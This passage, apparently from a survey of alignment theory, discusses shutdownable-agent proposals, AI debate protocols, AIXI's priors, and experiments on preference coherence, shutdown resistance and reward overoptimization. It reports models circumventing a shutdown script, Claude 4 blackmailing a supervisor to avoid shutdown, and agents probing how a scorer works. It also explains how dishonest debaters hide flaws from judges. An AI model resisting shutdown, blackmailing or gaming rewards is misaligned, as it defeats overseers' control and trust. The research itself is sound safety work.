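Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent should have many such preferences. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

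Real agents rarely know exactly when they will shut down, so they choose between lotteries. Suppose an agent writing a legal brief has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, in which case the brief would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The agent could take time off from the brief to write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. The expected score is $0.65 \times 3 + 0.35 \times 9 = 5.1$ without the script and $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 7 = 5.5$ with it. An agent that maximizes the expected score writes the script. An agent that is neutral in Thornley's sense does not, because the script makes the brief worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

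Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST and some further conditions imply a strong form of neutrality, in which the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. With equal weight on the two lengths, for example, the brief is worth 6 without the script and 4 with it. Much of the usual theory therefore still applies, which should help keep the agent useful.

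One further condition is that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will not pay to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, defend this by comparing a violator to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour. This is a small coherence argument, and accepting it is consistent with rejecting the larger one for expected utility maximization, since the condition does not require completeness. But it also relies on a prediction about what training removes.

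To conclude from neutrality that an agent will accept shutdown, we must also assume that resisting makes its results worse. Specifically, for every way of resisting shutdown, there must be a way of allowing it that gives better results for some trajectory length and worse results for none. If resisting made no difference to results, neutrality would not rule it out. Utility indifference needs the same assumption, but when resisting worsens results only slightly, it also needs the reward for shutdown to be nearly right. Thornley's proposal does not have this second requirement.

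### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues tested the training method in small gridworlds. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The grid has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent can do no better than collect the 2 in a short run, but it can collect the 3 in a long run.

The agent plays many runs in the same grid without being able to tell them apart. In run $i$, a coin worth $c$ earns the reward

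$$\lambda^{N - (i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

where $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. In the fifth run, if it has chosen three long runs and one short one, the multiplier is $0.9^{3-2} = 0.9$ for another long run and $0.9^{1-2} \approx 1.11$ for a short one. Since the agent can't tell which run it is in, it cannot alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

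They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. An agent that picks one length 97 percent of the time has roughly that neutrality score. The agents trained with this reward averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness.

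The formula equalizes the rewards for the two lengths by dividing by $m$, which designers may not know outside a gridworld. Thornley and colleagues therefore removed the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 still picks the less common length about 11 percent of the time, so the method tolerates large errors in balancing the rewards.

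In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results, so they reran those experiments and reported the new figures in an October 2026 update. On unfamiliar gridworlds, agents trained for neutrality scored about 0.75 on neutrality and were 11 or 17 percent more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduced overfitting.

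Cullen and colleagues also trained four language models on 2,048 prompts that let the model choose when to shut down and how good its work would be. On new tasks, the models' neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and they nearly always chose the better work. The researchers then gave the models problems like the one about the legal brief, a type that did not appear in training. The table shows how often the models paid to delay shutdown, including on a further test where paying raised the expected score only slightly.

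| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

General randomness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the models still declined to interfere at least 92 percent of the time when interfering would also have lowered the expected score. But on the main test, every model paid to delay shutdown in about two thirds of cases or more. The neutrality score of gpt-oss-20b was 0.88, close to the 0.90 that fair coin tosses would average on this test, so it had learned to choose randomly between lengths almost perfectly. It still paid three quarters of the time, so the further conditions that are supposed to lead from POST to neutrality apparently do not hold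 for this model.

The proposal also does not address one of the problems with utility indifference. A reply in the discussion below the update concedes that an agent with these preferences would build subagents if that looked worthwhile at every length. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to avoid an early shutdown by hiding what it was doing.

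### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts Thornley's first theorem but doubts that it shows how an agent would respond to a request. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, Thornley's agent may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to.

A request to shut down can change the agent's mind in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game. If running is worth 10 and shutting down 0, but the request convinces the agent that there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −1,000, running is now worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40.5$. Second, the agent may care about respecting the request itself. It would then object to disabling the button after being asked to shut down, which contradicts the last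 of Thornley's six assumptions.

Thornley argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thorstad answers that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is already inclined to ignore people's wishes in a catastrophe. He says, correctly, that the theorem gives no reason to expect such an inclination. But both of his mechanisms work only if the agent cares about the harm or about the people asking, and Thornley and colleagues describe their proposal as a second line of defence in case the agent cares about neither. The objection weakens the theorem as an argument that catastrophe is likely, but it does not show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

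Thorstad also argues that the safeguard reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Both agents count as perfectly useful by the measure used in the experiments, because each collects everything available at the length it chose. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

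Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that simply maximized coins would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. In the example of the legal brief, a neutral agent declines to buy more time rather than tossing a coin, which reduces the expected score from 5.5 to 5.1. People could recover some of the lost performance by deciding when to give the agent more time, but they would have to notice when it was worth it.

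### Giving up continuity instead

Benavoli and colleagues solve a version of the shutdown problem by dropping a different axiom. They first assume that the value of shutting down is independent of the value of the task, so the two values add. If the value of shutting down were fixed, the robot would again have a reason to seek or resist shutdown, so that value has to depend on what the human asked for.

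This is still not enough if the reward for obeying is finite. A robot that gets 100 for obeying will disobey for a task worth 150. They therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means the robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This priority makes the utilities non-Archimedean.

These preferences can be complete, but they violate continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson found only an "almost" money pump. Continuity requires that a good enough task result be worth some tiny risk of disobeying, and a robot with lexical priorities accepts no such risk. But almost any action could slightly change the chance that a shutdown command fails. A robot that could always reduce this chance a little further, say from one in a billion to one in two billion, would keep doing so and never start its task.

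## Proofs that assume unlimited computing power

The results about shutdown and expected utility concern what an agent prefers. Other results in alignment theory also depend on how much the agent can compute, and many assume it has unlimited computing power. Defenders of this assumption expect an unbounded solution to guide the search for a practical one, as exhaustive search guided the design of chess programs. Researchers have since examined the idealization closely in a proposal for supervising AI systems through debate and in the unbounded agent AIXI.

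### Debaters without limits

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. They hope the judge can follow the debate even when the question is far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if her counts add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that range in half, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add the counts and check whether that number is prime.

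Irving and colleagues prove a general version for a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps in its calculations grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If two optimal debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games of limited length. It is almost certainly much larger than NP, although nobody has proved this.

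The proof relies on the fact that every yes-or-no question $q$ in PSPACE is equivalent to a statement of the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

where $H$ is a polynomial-time test that the judge can run. The answer is yes exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good next statement, and so on until the test comes out in her favour.

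Optimal play in a debate can take an enormous amount of computation. A debate about how many primes lie below a 60-digit number needs only about 200 rounds, but Bob has to know which of Alice's figures are wrong. The fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take him around $10^{30}$ steps. They describe their complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

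### Flaws that neither side can find

A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If $p$ is an odd prime, then $2^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Dividing $2^{14}$ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. More refined tests work on numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor quickly.

Now suppose Alice claims that $x$ is prime, when it is really the product of two unknown 300-digit primes. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but not which interval to challenge. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide $x$, and Alice will win. An honest Alice could defend a real prime with the same argument, so Bob's failure tells the judge nothing. (Here the judge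 could run the test too, but other questions may have no such shortcut.)

This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits the example to Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, and notes that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments.

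With unlimited computing power, Bob would factor $x$, so the 2018 guarantee depends on that assumption. Giving both debaters more computing power helps the honest one, because hiding this flaw takes far less computation than finding it.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater to polynomial time but gives a dishonest one unlimited computing power. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. Bob no longer has to find a hidden factor, because Alice would have to write out a complete proof of her claim about $x$, and any proof of a false claim contains a step that Bob can recognize as wrong.

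In exchange, the theorem covers fewer questions, because it requires a polynomial-length argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. Nobody knows how to write such an argument for the number of primes below a 60-digit number, although that question is in PSPACE. The honest debater also has to predict human judgements very accurately, which the 2023 paper acknowledges may be too much to expect of real systems.

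People also disagree, so a second version treats each human judgement as random. It adds the assumption that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. An argument that needs 100 judgements to all come out "yes" can have a $K$ of about 100, because small shifts in the individual probabilities add up.

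The number of judgements in this version grows with $K^2$ and doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the argument. But with the numbers in the printed protocol, even a $K$ of 1 needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would presumably use far fewer.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

If debaters have to write everything out, they can't go straight to the point in dispute, which was much of the appeal of debate. The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, restores this ability by changing Bob's job. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward depends on the size of his error.

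Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way one level down, he is off by 0.01. She gains very little from the obfuscation.

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He can deny the main claim, and an honest Alice can show only that he is off by 0.1 on each part. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Alice's argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being judged wrongly,

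$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a $\rho$ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse it.

Alice needs stability only when she is honest. Without it, she may lose even when she is right, but Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average. The protocol is therefore better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones, and it may reject correct arguments that depend on every step, such as long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the mathematics to proof-checking software. The claim that a program contains no backdoor has a similar structure, because one bad line makes it false. To support that claim, Alice would need more redundant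 evidence, such as overlapping tests.

The exact definition of stability matters. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's overall probability.

The theorem has other conditions. An honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she uses. Each claim can have only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on some. Training must also give Bob time to adapt to each new version of Alice.

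The proof also does not provide a way to build Bob. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The resulting strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's, but the theorem does not show that training would find it.

### The cost of sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these conditions with a simpler protocol. Alice now gives her own answer to each subclaim. Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

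For example, suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random will reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 do, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can reject an argument that relies on such a narrow majority.

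In an argument with three such levels, Bob catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$ per debate. After 191 debates he has a 95 percent chance of having caught her, whereas an exhaustive check would cover $99^3 = 970{,}299$ statements. Deeper arguments still need many more debates, about three million for ten levels. The guarantee now applies to each question separately, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does, but Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims.

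Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box, where one can ask for verdicts but not see how people reach them. If the sensitivity is exactly 4 at each of three levels, any method that is right 95 percent of the time needs at least 58 judgements, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Within this framework, stability is therefore more than an assumption made for tractability, because a different protocol would also need many judgements to handle sensitive arguments.

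In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, a single AI system proves its answers to a judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of the paper's two methods requires that the answer stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, which is a special case of low sensitivity. The other requires human judgement to have a convenient algebraic structure.

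Limiting the debaters' computing power therefore weakened the 2018 result. Part of the difficulty now lies in the structure of arguments, because applying the newer theorems requires showing that the questions of interest have arguments that people could check in full, or stable arguments that an AI system can find. All of these proofs also treat human judgement, or its average, as the standard of truth, and the 2023 paper leaves open how to handle judges who are wrong about some questions.

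### AIXI and the choice of machine

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an idealized agent for unknown environments. No computer can run it exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit program. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

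The length of a program depends on the programming language. In the theory, a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, takes the place of the language. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because a fixed-length interpreter lets one machine run another's programs. Switching machines therefore changes $K$, and the bound on the number of wrong predictions, by at most a constant.

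Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's behaviour. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as sitting still, they construct a machine that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from the policy will bring it zero reward forever.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing world. Moving then has an expected reward of at most $1/101 \approx 0.0099$ per step. If AIXI expects 0.1 per step from sitting still, it will never move, even if pulling a lever beside it would give a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI can't discover the mistake from experience, because the punishing world looks exactly like the ordinary one until it moves.

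The new machine needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the original one. That would barely change the bound for a predictor, which can compare its forecasts with what happens at every step, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter construct another machine for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. The effects of two actions may be swapped or not at each step of that lifetime, and the machine gives every such pattern equal weight. Every action then has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal by AIXI's own standard.

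### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted as in AIXI's prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, but that is true only if AIXI and the test use the same machine.

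AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any two policies that differ in a way that affects reward, some environment gives the first more reward than the second.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) repeats another claim, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if it gives the true environment a nonzero prior probability. The AIXI that sits still is a counterexample, since it gives every computable environment a nonzero prior probability.

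Some guarantees still hold. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. If it maximizes only the next reward, it also predicts sequences well, because the threat of later punishment can't deter it. A Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic MDPs (roughly, environments where it can recover from any mistake) eventually acts optimally if it plans ever further ahead.

One possible remedy is to find a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that any suitable class of machines would have to exclude those that assign weights arbitrarily.

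Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter, since any policy is then optimal.

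Leike and Hutter left AIXI's computing power unlimited and varied the universal Turing machine that defines its prior, a choice that had looked like a matter of notation. Their argument applies generally to Bayesian agents with arbitrary priors, so restricting AIXI to a finite computer would not remove the problem. Unlimited computing power lets an agent work out what follows from its prior, but it does not determine which prior to use.

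The choice of universal Turing machine affects alignment arguments that treat AIXI as a model of what any sufficiently capable agent would do. For example, it can determine whether AIXI would seize control of its reward signal. With a suitable machine, AIXI would leave the signal alone as long as it expected a modest reward for doing so. AIXI can still serve as an example of how maximizing reward could go wrong, but it does not show that capable agents converge on one kind of behaviour. Arguments that use Solomonoff induction only for prediction are less vulnerable, although the constant in the error bound may be large.

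Choosing a rigged machine that deters AIXI from departing from a safe policy would add little to safety, because the designer would first need a program for that policy and could then simply run it.

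## Whether trained systems meet the models' shared assumptions

A robust theorem applies to a real system only where its core assumptions hold. Researchers can test language models, unlike AIXI, which nobody can run. Experiments now examine three things that alignment theorems assume or predict: coherent preferences, resistance to shutdown and optimization pressure on a proxy reward.

A system can behave as a theorem predicts without meeting the theorem's assumptions, just as planners could have segregated a city whose residents lacked the preferences in Schelling's model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a language model meets a theorem's core assumptions. The predicted behaviour has a 90 percent chance of appearing if the language model meets them, and a 60 percent chance, through other causes, if it doesn't. Observing the behaviour then raises the probability that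 the language model meets the core assumptions only from 50 to 60 percent.

### Coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if the choices were random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

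These are mostly stated preferences, while the theorems about shutdown concern what an agent does. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

The study reveals little about completeness, the assumption that matters most in Thornley's second theorem. The models had to reply "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues took decisive, consistent answers as a sign of completeness. But a buyer who is indifferent between a house and a flat may give split answers, and so may one who can't rank them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" for something else, the probability that a model picks an option on the menu at all, and both buyers would do that.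 A better test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers stay split. (The gridworld agents that Thornley and colleagues trained show that training can produce such gaps, but not that ordinary training does.)

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did improve one option in steps, though to test for consistency. They used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study, from least to most desirable. Sixteen model configurations then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

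On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-version sequences had no such reversal. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. A model that shows both patterns can prefer version 4 to the alternative, the alternative to version 5, and version 5 to version 4, a cycle that a money pump exploits.

The 59.5 percent figure is consistent with a fairly low error rate at each step. Each sequence has six steps, so a model with an independent 8 percent chance of a reversal at each step would complete about 61 percent of sequences without one. Neighbouring versions are also close in value, whereas three outcomes drawn from a list of 500 usually aren't. The two studies are therefore compatible if large models rank outcomes well on the whole but make mistakes between outcomes of similar value.

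The measure can also give a model too high a score, because a sequence passes even if the model's choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, at 80.1 percent, but a statistical test found a reliable trend in only 58 percent of its sequences, the lowest share of any configuration. Ajayi and colleagues report that in flat sequences the models usually chose one side nearly every time. A split near 50 percent would have been a sign of incomplete preferences.

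Their results conflict more directly with the claim that coherence grows with scale. The table gives the share of sequences without a reversal for models they tested both with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
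| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning helped five of the six models and made GLM-4.5 worse.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and also found that models complied more often when they reasoned first. But some of their tests gave the model an explicit goal, and a model can pass such a test by calculating well, whatever its own preferences. A model's choices may also depend heavily on the prompt, since models prompted to feel mild fear never gambled.

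Consistency also varies with the questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which differed in severity and order. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 could each be explained by a single ranking of moral principles, but no model was consistent in this way on all 12 sets of dilemmas.

Economists test whether choices are consistent by using budgets instead of direct questions. If a shopper buys bundle X when she could have afforded Y, and later buys Y when X would have cost less, no utility function in which more is better fits both choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 did very well on this test. On average, shrinking its budgets by less than 0.3 percent would have removed every contradiction. However, the choices involved only two goods, and another study found that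 giving a model an expert role made its choices much less consistent.

As of August 2026, Andrews considers it contested whether coherence emerges with scale. He found no budget test of whether a language model's beliefs and preferences *together* fit expected utility theory, as many alignment theorems assume. The evidence so far supports one part of the core, a roughly transitive ranking of outcomes within a given context, but does not settle whether preferences are complete. As Andrews stresses, coherence does not determine a model's goals, so even a perfectly coherent model might not meet the symmetry assumption of the power-seeking theorems.

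### Resistance to shutdown

Resistance to shutdown is a conclusion of the power-seeking theorems, although arguments for catastrophe use it as a premise. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models for it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, each model had to solve a list of maths problems and run a script to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the script again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

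The models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction."

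Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated whether conflicting instructions explained the models' failure to comply with shutdown. Their prompt gave shutdown priority over the task and explained that complying meant running the script again. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. All three still complied when the prompt added that a newer model would replace them. They also complied without the clarification when the shutdown came only after the task was finished.

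This is good evidence that, in this setting, the three models had no survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions. It is not evidence about Grok 4, the most resistant model in the original study, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test. It also doesn't rule out a simpler form of instrumental reasoning. A model that has to finish any task has a reason to stay on until the task is done, and the power-seeking theorems don't require any further desire to survive.

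Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that this gives much reason to expect resistance when a model's actions would lead to a catastrophe. He argues that the maths task involved no serious harm, that the evidence comes from one task in one study, and that clearer instructions weakened the result. He adds that the problem lay mostly with Grok 4, but this is true only of the runs in which the prompt asked for compliance. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at least 88 percent of the time. Still, he is right that resistance to shutdown during a maths task is a poor guide to behaviour in a catastrophe.

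Conflicting instructions may not explain every case. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most models in the study still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal, though some may have suspected they were being tested.

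These observations support the theorems' conclusion more than their core. The theorems count possible goals or parameters and assume a symmetry among them, but in the maths test the goal came from the prompt. The experiments give some support to one condition in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, that changing a parameter can redirect the system, because a few sentences in the prompt reversed the models' behaviour. But people choose prompts deliberately, so the number of possible prompts that lead to resistance doesn't show how often resistance will happen. The rates may also differ in newer models, since o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all date from 2025.

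### Pressure on a proxy reward

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy misranks some pair of policies, but training might never reach such a pair. Experiments on overoptimization test whether it does. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on most of these, and optimized a language model against each proxy.

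They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it also fit later data with up to 60,000, which they had not used to choose it.

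This kind of fall leads Kwa and colleagues to doubt that a proxy's errors are independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Some algorithms train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

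Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each could produce. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

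$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data impose a limit because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. With $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, the limit is about 4.2 standard deviations, and a divergence above 8.7 cannot raise it.

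The measured peaks did grow slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. If they were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40 percent. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. The peaks grew slowly with every proxy size, with and without noise, and with two optimization methods. But both methods only select or reweight answers the original model had already written, so they don't test what reinforcement learning might discover.

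Overoptimization is the case where observation supports both the core and the conclusion. The experimenters know both rewards, so they can see that the proxy differs from the gold reward and that optimizing the proxy eventually stops helping or does harm. But in all three studies, another AI model provides the gold reward. If AI judges make errors that people don't, the true reward may start to fall at a different point when it is based on human preferences.

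Evidence from agents performing tasks is harder to classify. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to act mainly to understand how the scorer worked. One would expect this kind of behaviour from training on a proxy, but observing it does not show which reward, if any, produced it.

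## Reporting what a theorem depends on

To check whether a language model meets a theorem's assumptions, readers need the paper to make clear what those assumptions are and which conclusions depend on them. Economists and machine-learning researchers have complained that too many papers leave this unclear.

### Mathiness

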